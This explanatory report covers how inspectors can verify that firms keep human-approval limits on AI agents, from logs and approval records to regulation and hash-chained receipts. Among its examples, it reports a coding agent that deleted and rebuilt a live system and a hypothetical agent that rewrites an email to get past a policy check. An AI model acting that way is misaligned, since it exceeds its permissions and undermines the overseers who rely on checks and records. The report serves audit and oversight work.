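# Verifying compliance with limits on AI agent autonomy

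## What has to be verified and who holds the evidence

An AI agent is an AI system that acts through other software to run code, send messages, order goods or pay bills. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines agents as systems that can decide and act with limited human supervision to reach complex goals. Because supervision is limited, some laws, contracts and company policies set autonomy limits, which are rules naming actions that an agent may not take until a person approves them. Regulators, auditors and compliance officers need evidence to check whether a firm keeps to these limits, and the firm itself usually wrote most of that evidence.

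Suppose a manufacturer lets an agent buy spare parts. Company policy requires someone in finance to approve any payment above €10,000 before the money leaves the account. In April an inspector asks the firm to prove that the agent kept to this rule throughout March.

The agent consists mainly of a language model, which the manufacturer rents from an outside company, and a harness, which is the software around the model. The model reads stock levels and supplier offers and works out what to do next, but it cannot pay anyone by itself. When it decides on a purchase, it produces a tool call, which is a request for another program to carry out an action, in this case paying a supplier €14,200. The harness receives the tool call and either passes it to the payment system or holds it until someone in finance responds.

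*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes three common patterns for involving a person: the harness requests approval before every consequential action, shows the results for review afterwards, or lets the agent run and stops only on a risk signal. Review afterwards cannot satisfy a rule that requires prior approval, but a risk signal can if it fires on every payment above the limit. A fixed sum is a much safer trigger than the model's own level of confidence.

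The manufacturer is the deployer, the organisation that runs an agent or offers it to users. If it had bought purchasing software with a built-in agent, the vendor would be the deployer. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) points out that a customer in that position sees only a filtered view of its own agent's activity. The inspector would have to ask the vendor for the rest.

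Approval can also be per-action or standing. The finance manager gives per-action approval if she consents to the €14,200 payment before it happens. Standing approval is consent in advance to any action within stated bounds, such as her authorising the agent in January to pay any listed supplier up to €20,000 per order until June. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that an auditor can still check approval of a clearly bounded batch, and that asking people to confirm actions one at a time may encourage them to trust the machine too readily. The policy has to specify which form counts, because a €14,200 payment made under the January authorisation alone complies only if standing approval is enough.

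### Four questions for the inspector

The manufacturer might show the inspector a screenshot of the approval step switched on, but this proves little. A configuration shows what an agent could do, as Zhao notes, and only the record of a run shows what it did. Developers' toolkits often provide the approval switch without the record. *Right to History* (2026) gives the example of LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents, whose pause function produces no verifiable history. The paper's broader complaint is that academia and industry have built the rules for agents and neglected the evidence.

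The inspector's job comes down to four questions:

1. Did the records capture every action the agent took?
2. Did an approval precede each restricted action?
3. Did the approver really decide?
4. Did any agent act outside the records altogether?

The completeness of the log has to be verified first because the other checks rely on it. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that in all of them, only the harness, the program that carries out the tool calls, writes the record. The study also compared saved records with a separate ledger kept outside the harness. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks, had left tool calls out of its records on 19 of 28 runs with one model. When the model sent several tool calls in a single reply, the harness refused the reply and stored neither the reply nor the refusal. The refused calls never ran,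 so no completed actions were missing from the records in this case, but every record looked orderly and a reader had no way to notice the gap.

A log can also record an action but omit details needed to check compliance. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a log that shows a database query without its arguments or result. Similarly, the manufacturer's log might show a payment without the amount. The inspector then cannot tell whether the €10,000 rule applied or whether it was followed, however many other entries the log contains.

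To show that approval came before a payment, the firm needs an approval record, which is stored evidence of who approved which action and when. The inspector has to match that record to the payment by payee, amount and time. Zhao gives a constructed example in which an agent emails a document to an outside press address after someone clicks to confirm in a chat window. The mail gateway logs the delivery. The firm's policy required a permission that named the recipient and the file, but the firm's authorisation server, a separate system that issues permissions, holds none for this email. The email therefore broke the policy, even though a user's account registered the click.

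Matching an agent's actions to human approvals is difficult because current tools rarely record an approval as a separate step. Nian and colleagues imagine an agent that tries to send an email, triggers a policy check, rewrites the text and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. If the log holds only the final email, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent followed the policy throughout or found a way around it. In February 2026, Booth and colleagues were still asking the public how to link an agent's actions to a human authorisation.

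Even a faultless approval record proves only that someone using the finance manager's account gave consent before the payment, not that she read the request. A software engineer interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues blamed recent cloud outages on developers who gave agents too much freedom, reviewed the output less critically over time and lost track of what the agents had done. Logs can give grounds to suspect careless review, for example if two hundred approvals arrive four seconds apart, but stronger evidence requires testing the approvers.

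Some agents appear in no log because nobody listed them. For example, a buyer at another plant may have set up a second purchasing agent on a private subscription. The inspector would then be misled even though the official agent's log is complete. To find undeclared agents, the inspector uses reconciliation, which means comparing the firm's records with those that outsiders hold and looking for entries that appear on only one side. A mismatch rarely shows what caused it. In Zhao's example, the mail gateway shows four external emails and the agent's log shows three. The agent may have sent the extra one outside its logged path, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account.

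Proving a breach is much easier than proving compliance. One payment of €14,200 with no match in a complete set of approval records shows that the firm broke its rule. To prove that the firm kept the rule, a verifier has to account for every payment in March. Zhao proves that no sound method can do this from the firm's own records alone if the firm may omit actions from its log but never invents them. The argument uses two versions of March with identical logs. In one of them, the agent also made an unapproved payment that the log omits. Anyone who reads only the log must reach the same verdict for both, so a verdict of "compliant" would be wrong in one of them.

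### Which party can see what

The inspector therefore needs records that the manufacturer did not write. Several outside parties hold such records, and each sees a different part of the purchase.

| Party | What it can see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer (the manufacturer) | The model's inputs and outputs, the tool calls and the approvals, if it chooses to keep them | Agents that staff run outside its systems |
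| Model provider | Text that enters and leaves the model, with the time and the customer account | What the harness did with a tool call, and approvals inside the firm's own software |
| Cloud provider | How much computing power a customer uses | The purpose of the work, and any approval |
| Service provider (the supplier's web shop) | The order, and the shop account behind it | The model and its customer account, and often whether an agent or a person placed the order |
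| Payment provider | Amount, payee, time and paying account | Who approved the payment, unless the approval runs through its own system |

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes an "observability gap" between the model provider and the party that deals with the agent. The provider can tie each call to a customer account but cannot see what the agent then does in the world. The other party, such as a web shop, sees what the agent does there but cannot tie it to an account. The paper's example is a 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face was reconstructing an automated attack on its systems while OpenAI separately noticed odd activity in one of its own evaluations, and the source became clear only when the two investigations were connected.

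Outside records can also be thin or absent. Bollinger and colleagues report that some model providers let business customers switch off the logging of inputs and outputs, and a firm that runs a downloadable model on its own hardware has no model provider at all. They estimate that an agent run this way leaves almost no traces visible to outsiders. That estimate is too low for a purchasing agent, because its payments still pass through a bank or a card network. It is more accurate for a rule against deleting internal files, because outsiders have no record of a deletion on the firm's own disks.

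### The three visibility measures

Much of the present discussion goes back to *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024), which assessed three measures for learning who uses AI agents, where, how and why. An agent identifier is a mark or credential that shows outside parties they are dealing with an agent, and sometimes which one. It could be an extra line in the header of a request to a web shop. Real-time monitoring means checking an agent's activity as it happens, mostly with software, so that the deployer or a service provider can step in. Activity logs keep some of the agent's inputs and outputs for later investigation.

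All three would be useful in the manufacturer's case. Chan suggests in a blog summary of the paper, also titled *Visibility into AI Agents*, that a deployer could send a bank a unique ID for the agent and flag payments above a certain sum for the user to review. Someone reading the logs later might also find a consequential action that nobody approved.

But Chan and colleagues proposed the measures for visibility in general, not as proof of approval, and asked for further study before anyone put them into practice. From an identifier, the bank learns that an agent is paying, but nothing about the finance manager. Monitoring comes closer, since one of their suggestions is to pause a large transaction until the deployer has verified the user's explicit approval. They also stress, as a privacy advantage, that monitoring requires no stored logs, but an inspector in April cannot check a pause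 that left no record. Activity logs do last, but the deployer normally keeps them, so the inspector again has to rely on the firm's own account. None of the measures shows whether the approver really decided.

Later guidance puts more weight on verification. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes a principle that authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's actions during and after a run. Developers are to build the logging, and deployers are to configure and protect it. When several agents work together, the operator of the layer that coordinates them must keep their audit trails consistent across companies. The quality of the manufacturer's log may therefore depend on a software developer with whom the inspector has no contact.

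### Four situations

How far the inspector can rely on the firm's own records depends on the firm, and a check that works well in one situation can fail in another.

The mildest case is an honest error, where the firm means to keep the limit but something breaks. In SWE-agent, for example, the missing tool calls came from the way the software handled certain replies. Such a firm hands over all the evidence it has, and comparing that evidence with the bank's list of payments has a good chance of exposing the fault.

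A careless firm has adopted the rule but does not check that it works. An outage at Amazon Web Services in December 2025 is a borderline case. According to Bollinger and colleagues, a coding agent assigned to fix a routine bug deleted and rebuilt a live system, and the service was down for 13 hours. The agent, Kiro, requests authorisation by default before it acts. The Decoder, drawing on the Financial Times, reported that the company had treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers who used them, with the same permissions, and that the engineers did not need the second person's approval that such changes normally require. Amazon rejects the emphasis on AI. It blames "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls" and describes a brief interruption to one cost-reporting service in one of its 39 regions. In both accounts the access permissions were wrong, which matters more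 to an inspector than who was to blame, and a screenshot of Kiro's default settings would not have revealed the problem.

A deceiving firm knowingly breaks the limit and arranges its records to hide it. It may backdate approvals, leave payments out of the log or run an agent that it never lists. Because the firm controls the harness, the log and the approval system, agreement among them does not show that the firm complied. Zhao treats a mail gateway or authorisation server as independent when another team runs it. This works well against error, but another team in the same company may not be independent enough if management is behind the deception. Records from a bank or a model provider are better evidence, provided the outsider is honest. Chocron and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and exclude a colluding model provider from their analysis.

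An inspector may have no power to make an operator abroad hand over evidence. If a foreign company's agent buys from a domestic supplier, the inspector may be able to obtain only the supplier's order book and the domestic bank's record of the payment. These can show that the purchase took place and what it cost, but not whether anyone approved it, because any record of approval is on a server in another country.

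## Writing a limit that can be checked

An inspector can look for a breach only if the limit defines one. Suppose the manufacturer's policy had read, "Staff shall exercise meaningful human oversight of the purchasing agent." The finance manager might glance at a spending chart every Friday and believe she complies, while the inspector might expect her to read every order. If they disagreed about whether she had complied in March, even a complete log for the month would not settle it.

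Stating a level of autonomy helps a little. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from the agent's capability, and defines five levels. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) adapts them for regulated work. The levels are based on the person's role, which ranges from operator (commanding each sub-task) through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer (watching an agent that runs by itself). The manufacturer's agent belongs at the approver level, where it carries out the work but pauses for explicit approval before "consequential actions", a term about as vague as "meaningful".

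Safin and Balta add a second scale for what the agent can reach and change. It runs from a model that only reasons over text supplied to it, through read-only access and easily reversed changes such as drafts, to payments and other changes that are hard to undo. Who authorised an action doesn't affect whether it can be undone. A mistaken transfer of €14,200 is just as hard to recover if the finance manager approved it. The scale is a good guide to which actions need a limit, but someone still has to write the limit itself.

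### From a phrase to a rule

A testable rule needs an action class, a threshold, an eligible approver, a time limit and a required record.

The action class "payments" should cover any act that commits the firm to pay a supplier, including an order on 30 days' credit, which creates a debt before any money moves. Defining the class by the names of the agent's tools is risky, because a software update may add another tool that can make such commitments.

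The rule has to state whether the €10,000 threshold includes tax and delivery, because an order of €9,800 comes to €11,662 with 19% VAT. The threshold should also trigger the pause automatically. Safin and Balta distinguish a checkpoint, which always stops the work at a fixed step, from an escalation, where the agent decides when to stop. Checkpoints by design let an inspector check where review takes place. With escalation alone, the inspector would have to judge whether the agent ought to have been unsure on 12 March, which the log is unlikely to show. A firm can still use escalation for odd cases below the threshold.

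"Someone in finance" is too loose a description of the approver. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that firms often offer an organisational chart as proof of oversight. Better evidence would identify the reviewer, what that person may decide, what triggers an intervention, where problems are escalated and what happened when the system misbehaved. For the purchasing agent, the firm needs a dated list of approvers and their deputies, since the person who held the post in March may have left by April. The rule should bar whoever requested a purchase from approving it. It should also require the approver to be human, or the firm could argue that a second AI agent's approval counts.

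Consent has to come before the commitment, and it should expire so that the firm can't use an approval from 2 March to justify another payment of the same amount on 28 March. The rule also has to settle what happens if nobody answers, and the safe choice is for the agent not to pay.

Finally, an outsider must be able to use the record to match each approval to a payment. This is harder if approvers can change requests. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, lets a person approve, edit or reject each tool call, according to the companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026). If an approver edits a request, the record must include both versions, and the payment must match the edited one. The record should also include refusals, because a refusal followed by a payment to the same supplier is a strong sign of a breach.

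The policy might now read:

> The agent may not commit the firm to pay a supplier more than €10,000, including tax and delivery, unless a listed finance approver who did not request the purchase has consented to that payment in the previous 24 hours. Each consent covers one payment. If nobody answers, the agent does not pay. The firm keeps a record of every request and decision for three years, including the approver, time, payee, amount and order number.

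The inspector can now check each order above €10,000 against these conditions, and nobody has to debate what "meaningful" means.

### Four forms of limit

A firm can involve a person through per-action approval, standing approval, a veto window, or monitoring with the power to stop the agent. These methods leave very different evidence.

| Form | How it works | Evidence of compliance | Main weakness |
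|---|---|---|---|
| Per-action approval | The agent waits for consent to one action | One earlier consent for each action | A click may not reflect a real decision |
| Standing approval | A person consents in advance to actions within stated bounds | The dated authorisation, and proof that every action stayed within it | Loose bounds can cover almost anything |
| Veto window | The agent announces an action and goes ahead unless someone objects in time | A delivered notice, and an action no earlier than the end of the window | Silence looks the same whether or not anyone read the notice |
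| Monitoring with power to stop | A person watches the agent and can halt it | Duty rosters, alerts, past interventions and tests of the stop control | A month without interventions proves little |

Per-action approval is the easiest form to check because each restricted action needs its own consent, so forty restricted payments need forty consents. That doesn't settle whether regulators should require it. With standing approval, the inspector checks that each action was within the bounds and took place before the approval expired or the manager withdrew it.

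A veto window leaves good evidence about timing. If the buyer has two hours to object and the notice arrives at 10:00, an order at 11:30 breaks the rule. An order at 12:05 complies, even if the buyer was on holiday and never saw the notice. The firm can ask the buyer to acknowledge each notice, but the procedure then takes nearly as much attention as approving each action.

Monitoring is the hardest to verify, because an attentive supervisor with nothing to stop leaves much the same record as an absent one. Regular drills help. Once a month, the firm can halt the agent without warning the supervisor, then record how soon the supervisor noticed and whether the agent stopped.

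One product can combine several forms of human oversight. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. "The agent has human oversight" would be true of all three, so a limit has to state which form applies to each class of action.

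### China's three classes of decision

On 8 May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China and two other government bodies issued the *Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents*. The full translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* lists three classes of decision: those only users may make, those that need a user's authorisation, and those the agent may make by itself. Agents must not exceed their authorisation. Users keep the right to know about an agent's autonomous actions and the final say over them.

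The classes are a sensible way to start sorting an agent's actions, but the document does not assign actions to them. Geopolitechs raises automatic orders, payments, file deletion and customer emails as questions for product designers. "User" also needs a definition, since it could mean the buyer who typed the request, the finance manager or the whole company. A final say is worth little after an irreversible payment has gone out, so the autonomous class best suits actions that someone can still stop or undo.

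Accounts of the document disagree about whether it is binding. Sarah Zhao, in *China's new AI rules*, groups it with two other regulatory developments of July 2026 and sees a shift towards detailed, operational rules. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) calls it a set of guidelines. China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* describes it as a supporting document for the State Council's "AI+" programme, with legislation to follow. The China Policy piece summarises a report by the news outlet Caixin and comments by the lawyer Wang Xinrui.

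The official text supports the weaker reading. It contains no commencement date, no penalties and no procedure for enforcing the three classes against a firm. Its last part directs the ministries to coordinate, refine supporting policies and evaluate progress. Much of the rest sets out work to be done. For example, authorities are to "explore" verifiable and traceable records of agent behaviour in key uses, possibly with blockchain. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions* (2026) likewise describes the document as a concrete measure for carrying out the AI+ programme. By itself, the document gives a private firm no enforceable duty to sort its agent's decisions into three classes.

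The classes could still gain force in other ways. For sensitive sectors, the document provides for filing, testing and product recalls under laws and standards, and it supports mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, media and public security. Wang thinks the document is aimed at government bodies, state-owned enterprises and large platform companies. These organizations may follow it closely whatever its legal status.

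### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is binding law, but its articles on logging and human oversight cover only high-risk systems, and they do not apply yet. The Act also uses "deployer" differently. A manufacturer that buys purchasing software with a built-in agent is the deployer under the Act, and the vendor is the "provider".

The European Commission's *Article 12* text requires that a high-risk system technically allow the automatic recording of events over its lifetime. It mostly leaves open which events the log must contain, except for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. For that use, according to datenschutz notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act*, the log must cover the period of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match and the identity of the people who verified the result. A rule for payments could copy the last requirement,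 which is close to an approval record.

Article 14 deals with human oversight. The passages that Bengio and colleagues quote require that people be able to intervene in the system's operation, interrupt it with a stop button, and disregard, override or reverse its output. An inspector can test these abilities, for example by pressing the button, but a system could pass even if no one had approved any of its actions. Article 26 also requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it does not require anyone to approve specific actions either.

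The European Commission's *Article 26* text requires deployers to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Article 19, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces, places the same duty on providers. Six months is short for an audit. A firm that kept only the minimum could delete its log of 1 March at the start of September, and an auditor who arrived in January would not find it. The duty also might not cover an approval sent by ordinary email, which may not count as a log that the AI system generated automatically. The manufacturer's rule therefore sets its own period of three years and explicitly names the approval record.

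The high-risk duties were to begin on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), six days before the deadline. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include all the articles above. The new dates are:

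- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems embedded in regulated products

An agent that buys spare parts would probably fall outside both groups, while one that ranks the manufacturer's job applicants would probably fall in the first. Firms that want to prepare early have little official detail to work from. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, a system that follows the EU's harmonised standards is presumed to comply with the Act. By that month, only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covered quality management.

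### The Singapore principle

The 2026 Singapore Consensus has no legal force, but its principle on human oversight is structured most like a testable rule. Bengio and colleagues accept that people cannot approve every step in an agent's long chains of actions. They call for structured human decisions at defined points, based on how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. They also cite four triggers for approval from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, outlier behaviour and boundaries that the user sets.

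Outlier behaviour is the hardest of these to check. The manufacturer would have to define it numerically, for example as a unit price more than 30% above the last one it paid.

The principle also allows graduated autonomy, in which a firm may relax its approval requirements once an agent has proved reliable. The inspector then has to know which limit applied on which day. If the firm raised its threshold from €10,000 to €15,000 on 20 March, an unapproved payment of €14,200 would have broken the rule on 19 March but complied with it on 21 March. The firm should keep every version of the limit, with its date, the name of the person who changed it and the performance data behind the change. Without these records, a dishonest firm could excuse a breach by claiming that it had already raised the threshold.

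### Split payments and cumulative limits

The manufacturer's draft rule still has a serious gap: it applies to each payment separately, so it doesn't limit how much the agent can spend in a month without approval. Suppose the agent buys parts worth €14,200 in three orders, €6,000 on 3 March, €3,500 on 9 March and €4,700 on 17 March. No order exceeds €10,000, so none needs approval, and a perfect log would show full compliance. With a threshold of T per payment, the agent can spend a total of S without approval by splitting it into S/T payments, rounded up. For €60,000, that is six payments.

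An order can be split into payments below the threshold without anyone intending it, for example when the supplier ships the parts in three consignments and invoices each one separately. Several payments just below the threshold, to the same payee and with the same order number, are grounds for suspicion. But the inspector would have to show that someone split the order on purpose, and the draft rule does not forbid deliberate splitting.

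A cumulative limit can be checked without knowing the agent's intent. The agent needs approval for any order that would bring its unapproved orders from that supplier to more than €10,000 over 30 days, counting the day of the order. In the example, the total is €6,000 after the first order and €9,500 after the second. The third would bring it to €14,200, so the harness holds it. If finance approves the €4,700 order, the unapproved total stays at €9,500. On 2 April, the €6,000 order of 3 March drops out of the 30-day period and the total falls to €3,500.

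The firm can now state that unapproved orders from one supplier cannot total more than €10,000 in any 30-day period. The last unapproved order in the period went ahead without approval only because the total, including that order, was still within the limit. A single order of €14,200 also exceeds the limit, so the cumulative rule can replace the old threshold.

The 30-day window has to move forward each day, because a total that resets each calendar month would allow €10,000 on 31 March and another €10,000 on 1 April. The total should include spending by all the firm's agents, and all companies with the same owner should count as one supplier. It should also include orders still in progress, or two requests made in the same second could each pass a check that misses the other. The firm also needs a second ceiling for all suppliers together, say €40,000, to cover a purchase split among unrelated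 suppliers.

Standing approvals need the same fix. The January authorisation allowed orders of up to €20,000 each until June but did not limit their total.

### Limits for the purchasing agent

The table below applies China's three classes and the four forms of limit to the manufacturer's agent. The figures are illustrative.

| Action | Class of decision | Limit | Record that would prove compliance |
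|---|---|---|---|
| Read stock levels and compare offers | Left to the agent | The agent's account can read data but not change it | Dated history of the account's permissions |
| Negotiate prices by chat | Left to the agent | A buyer on duty watches and can stop the chat; the agent cannot accept an offer | Duty roster, chat log, monthly tests of the stop control |
| Cancel an order before shipping | Left to the agent | Veto window of four working hours | Delivered notice, the buyer's acknowledgement, the supplier's time for the cancellation |
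| Buy from a listed supplier within the €10,000 cumulative limit | Needs authorisation | Standing approval, which finance renews every six months | Signed authorisation, dated supplier list, order history with running totals, supplier invoices |
| Buy above the cumulative limit | Needs authorisation | Per-action approval from finance, valid once and for 24 hours | Earlier consent with payee, amount and order number; a matching supplier invoice |
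| Send a technical drawing to a supplier | Needs authorisation | Per-action approval that names the recipient and the file | Consent with the address and a code computed from the file's contents; a matching entry in the mail gateway's log |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Reserved to humans | Two employees make the change after phoning the supplier | Both employees' entries in the supplier database, note of the call, no change from the agent's account |
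| Change its own limits, approvers or logs | Reserved to humans | The agent's account has no access | History of permissions, and of every change with the employee who made it |

For the two reserved actions, the inspector can check the agent's permissions instead of matching consents to actions one by one. If the agent's account had no permission to change bank details at any time in March, the agent could not have changed them through that account. The firm could handle large purchases similarly by letting the agent draft orders that only a finance employee can send.

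The permission histories, duty rosters and approver lists usually exist only in the firm's own systems, where an administrator may be able to rewrite them.

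## Recording approvals in a log that shows tampering

If the agent paid €14,200 without approval on 12 March, an administrator could add an approval dated 11 March to an ordinary log in minutes, and the inspector would find nothing wrong. Cryptography can expose such an edit, but only if each approval covers one exact payment and someone outside the firm holds a little evidence of what the log contained.

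### One payment through the gateway

An approval gateway is a program that sits between the agent and the systems it acts on. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) describes one still under construction. The gateway lets each tool call through, holds it for a person's approval, or refuses it. It follows fixed rules without using a language model and refuses any call that no rule covers.

For the approval itself, Schrock (2026), in *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions*, sets out a detailed format. The document is a draft posted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body behind many of the internet's technical standards. If the manufacturer combined the two designs, the payment would go as follows:

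1. At 10:02 on 12 March the agent asks to pay a supplier €14,200 for order 5127. The amount is over the limit, so the gateway holds the call.
2. The gateway writes the tool's name and all its arguments in a standard form and computes a hash of that text.
3. The finance manager's phone shows her the payee, bank account, amount and order number, along with the clause of the policy that stopped the payment.
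4. She approves with her fingerprint. The phone signs the hash together with the policy version, a random one-time number and an expiry time.
5. The gateway recomputes the hash from the call it is about to send. If the hash matches, the signature is valid, and the approval is neither expired nor already used, the gateway marks it as used and makes the payment.
6. The gateway records the result, including the bank's reference number.

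A hash is a short code that a program computes from data of any length. SHA-256, the function that most of these designs use, produces a 256-bit hash, usually written as 64 characters. The same data always produces the same hash, even a small change produces a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. If the agent changes the supplier's bank account after the manager has approved, the new hash won't match the one she approved. The standard form in step 2 matters because "14200" and "14,200.00" would otherwise produce different hashes.

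The approval in Schrock's example lasts 15 minutes, while the manufacturer's rule allows 24 hours. Single use is harder to guarantee, because two plants that each run a gateway with its own list of used approvals could both accept the same one. Schrock acknowledges that an approval by itself can't prevent this, so all the firm's gateways have to share one list. If the manager edits the amount, she has to sign a new hash. She also signs refusals, which permanently close the request.

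Schrock considers a misleading screen the most serious risk in the design. The phone might show €1,420 while the hash covers €14,200, and the signature would still be genuine. The draft therefore requires the phone to build its display from the same data that went into the hash. For the largest actions, an independent party must also show the key details through a second channel. The manufacturer's bank could do this by texting the payee and amount to the manager, though even then nothing would prove that she read them.

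### Who holds the approver's key

A digital signature uses a private key to make signatures and a public key to check them. A valid signature proves that a person or program applied the private key to that exact text. If the finance manager's private key were stored on the server where the agent runs, the agent or an administrator could approve the agent's payments, and the record would look the same as if she had approved them herself.

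Schrock ranks keys by who holds them. The strongest is a key that never leaves the approver's phone or security token and works only after a fingerprint or PIN. A software key on the approver's own computer is weaker. In the weakest arrangement, the company running the approval service signs on the approver's behalf after a login. Schrock advises treating that signature as the company's assertion.

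Keeping the key on the phone still leaves an opening, because whoever controls the directory that links public keys to approvers can register a new key under the finance manager's name and approve payments with it. Schrock proposes keeping the directory out of the approval service's sole control and having the customer's organisation sign it. That protects the manufacturer from its software vendor, but the manufacturer could still use a false key to deceive the inspector. To partly guard against this, the inspector can ask the finance manager to sign a fresh random number on her phone, then check that signature against the public key in the March records. This won't help if she is part of the deception or signs under pressure.

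### What the record has to contain

A record is sufficient if an outsider can tell from it whether the limit applied and whether the firm kept to it. For the purchasing agent, the record needs the following fields.

| Part | Fields | What the inspector can check |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Sequence number, time, agent and software version, tool, every argument in readable form | Whether the limit applied |
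| Rule | Policy version and clause, running totals at that moment | Which limit was in force |
| Decision | Approver, answer, time of display, time of answer, expiry, one-time number, hash of the action, signature | Whether a listed person consented to this payment beforehand |
| Outcome | Whether the action ran, when, and the bank's or supplier's reference | Whether the payment matches outside records |
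| Standing approval, if used | Who granted it, permitted tools and suppliers, ceilings per order and in total, start, end, any withdrawal, signature | Whether the action stayed within its bounds |
| Sub-agent, if used | Parent agent, sub-agent, task, authority passed on, link to the parent's authority | Whether the sub-agent had more authority than its parent |
| Log entry | Hash of the previous entry, program that wrote the entry, that program's signature | Whether someone changed the log later |

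Logging tool-call arguments in readable form can conflict with privacy. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), another IETF draft, bans raw inputs and outputs from the log and stores a hash of each tool call's arguments. The inspector could use that hash to confirm an amount the firm discloses, but could not search the log for payments above €10,000. The draft lets firms keep the raw data in a separate system, linked by record number. The manufacturer would have to keep that system for the full three years too.

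Sharif's format can also easily leave it unclear who approved an action. In the draft's worked example, a payment agent transfers £500 on its own decision, which is recorded as type "approve" with a confidence of 0.97. The format has a field for a human override but none for ordinary human consent, so an inspector who searched for "approve" would count approvals that no human gave.

*Binding Named-Human Authorization Evidence into Agent-Action Records* (Schrock, 2026) lists eleven documents, including Sharif's, that reserve a place for human authorisation without defining what belongs there. Under Schrock's rules, a missing approval never counts as consent, and a field that merely asserts approval carries no weight. The record must contain either the approver's signature or a hash of the signed approval, and the approval must be for the recorded action.

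Standing approvals need a trustworthy date as well as bounds. In the Delegation Receipt Protocol, a draft posted to the IETF, the user signs the scope and time window and publishes them to a log before the agent starts, which makes it hard to invent the authorisation later. For limits on totals, *AADP* (Saha, 2026) proposes budgets that several tools share, even if the tools have different names. The manufacturer needs this for its cumulative limit, because an agent could otherwise spend €9,000 through "pay invoice" and another €9,000 through "place order".

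Racioppi's design also lets someone approve an action after it has happened, by adding a signed entry without changing the earlier ones. A firm may want this for its accounts, but a late approval doesn't undo a breach, so the inspector should compare the approval time with the payment time, however the entry is labelled.

An agent may also pass work to a sub-agent, such as one that buys only hydraulic parts. Racioppi allows this only if the authority narrows at each step: the sub-agent may use only tools its parent could use, its authority may not last longer than its parent's, and any action that needed a person's confirmation still needs it. *Pre-Exec AI Auth SCITT Profile* (2026), also posted to the IETF, defines a similar check on authority passed from parent to child.

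This narrowing rule doesn't limit combined spending. Suppose the purchasing agent may spend €10,000 and passes that full limit to each of two sub-agents. Neither has more authority than its parent, but together they can spend €20,000. Racioppi lists how quotas interact with delegation as an open design question. The manufacturer's cumulative limit prevents this overspending if its shared total also covers sub-agents. Every record should show the balance before and after the payment.

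### Chaining the records

To make later edits visible, the gateway computes a code for each record from the record itself and the previous record's code:

h_i = H(h_(i-1) || record_i)

H is the hash function, h_i is the code for record i, and the two bars mean that the program joins the two pieces end to end. Each code therefore depends on every earlier record.

A reader can check a toy version with a calculator. Each record is an amount in euros, written with five digits. The previous two-digit code goes in front of the amount, and the new code is the remainder when the resulting seven-digit number is divided by 97. The chain starts from 00.

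| Record | Amount | Number to divide by 97 | Code | Code if record 3 becomes €9,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €12,500 | 0012500 | 84 | 84 |
| 2 | €10,800 | 8410800 | 27 | 27 |
| 3 | €14,200 | 2714200 | 43 | 87 |
| 4 | €11,300 | 4311300 | 38 | 21 |
| 5 | €18,000 | 3818000 | 80 | 05 |

Suppose the third payment had no approval, and an administrator changes it to €9,200 so that it falls below the limit. Anyone who repeats the calculation now gets 87 for record 3, while the log contains 43. If the administrator replaces the 43 as well, record 4 no longer fits, because 8711300 leaves 21 and the log contains 38. (A two-digit code would miss about one change in a hundred. With SHA-256 the chance is negligible.)

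But an administrator who controls the whole log can recompute the rest of the chain as 87, 21 and 05, so that the hashes all match. At Sharif's estimate of 0.01 milliseconds per hash, this takes about 0.03 milliseconds. Signatures on the records don't prevent this if the same administrator can use the gateway's signing key.

The defence is to lodge the latest code outside the firm. If an auditor received the code 80 on the evening of the fifth payment, a chain that now ends in 05 exposes the edit. The auditor should also keep the number of records, because someone could delete entries from the end of the log. Sahu (2026) points out in *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* that a chain without its last few entries still passes every internal check. Without record 5, for example, the toy chain ends correctly in 38. The auditor has to store only the short code and the record count,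 and doesn't need to see any payment data.

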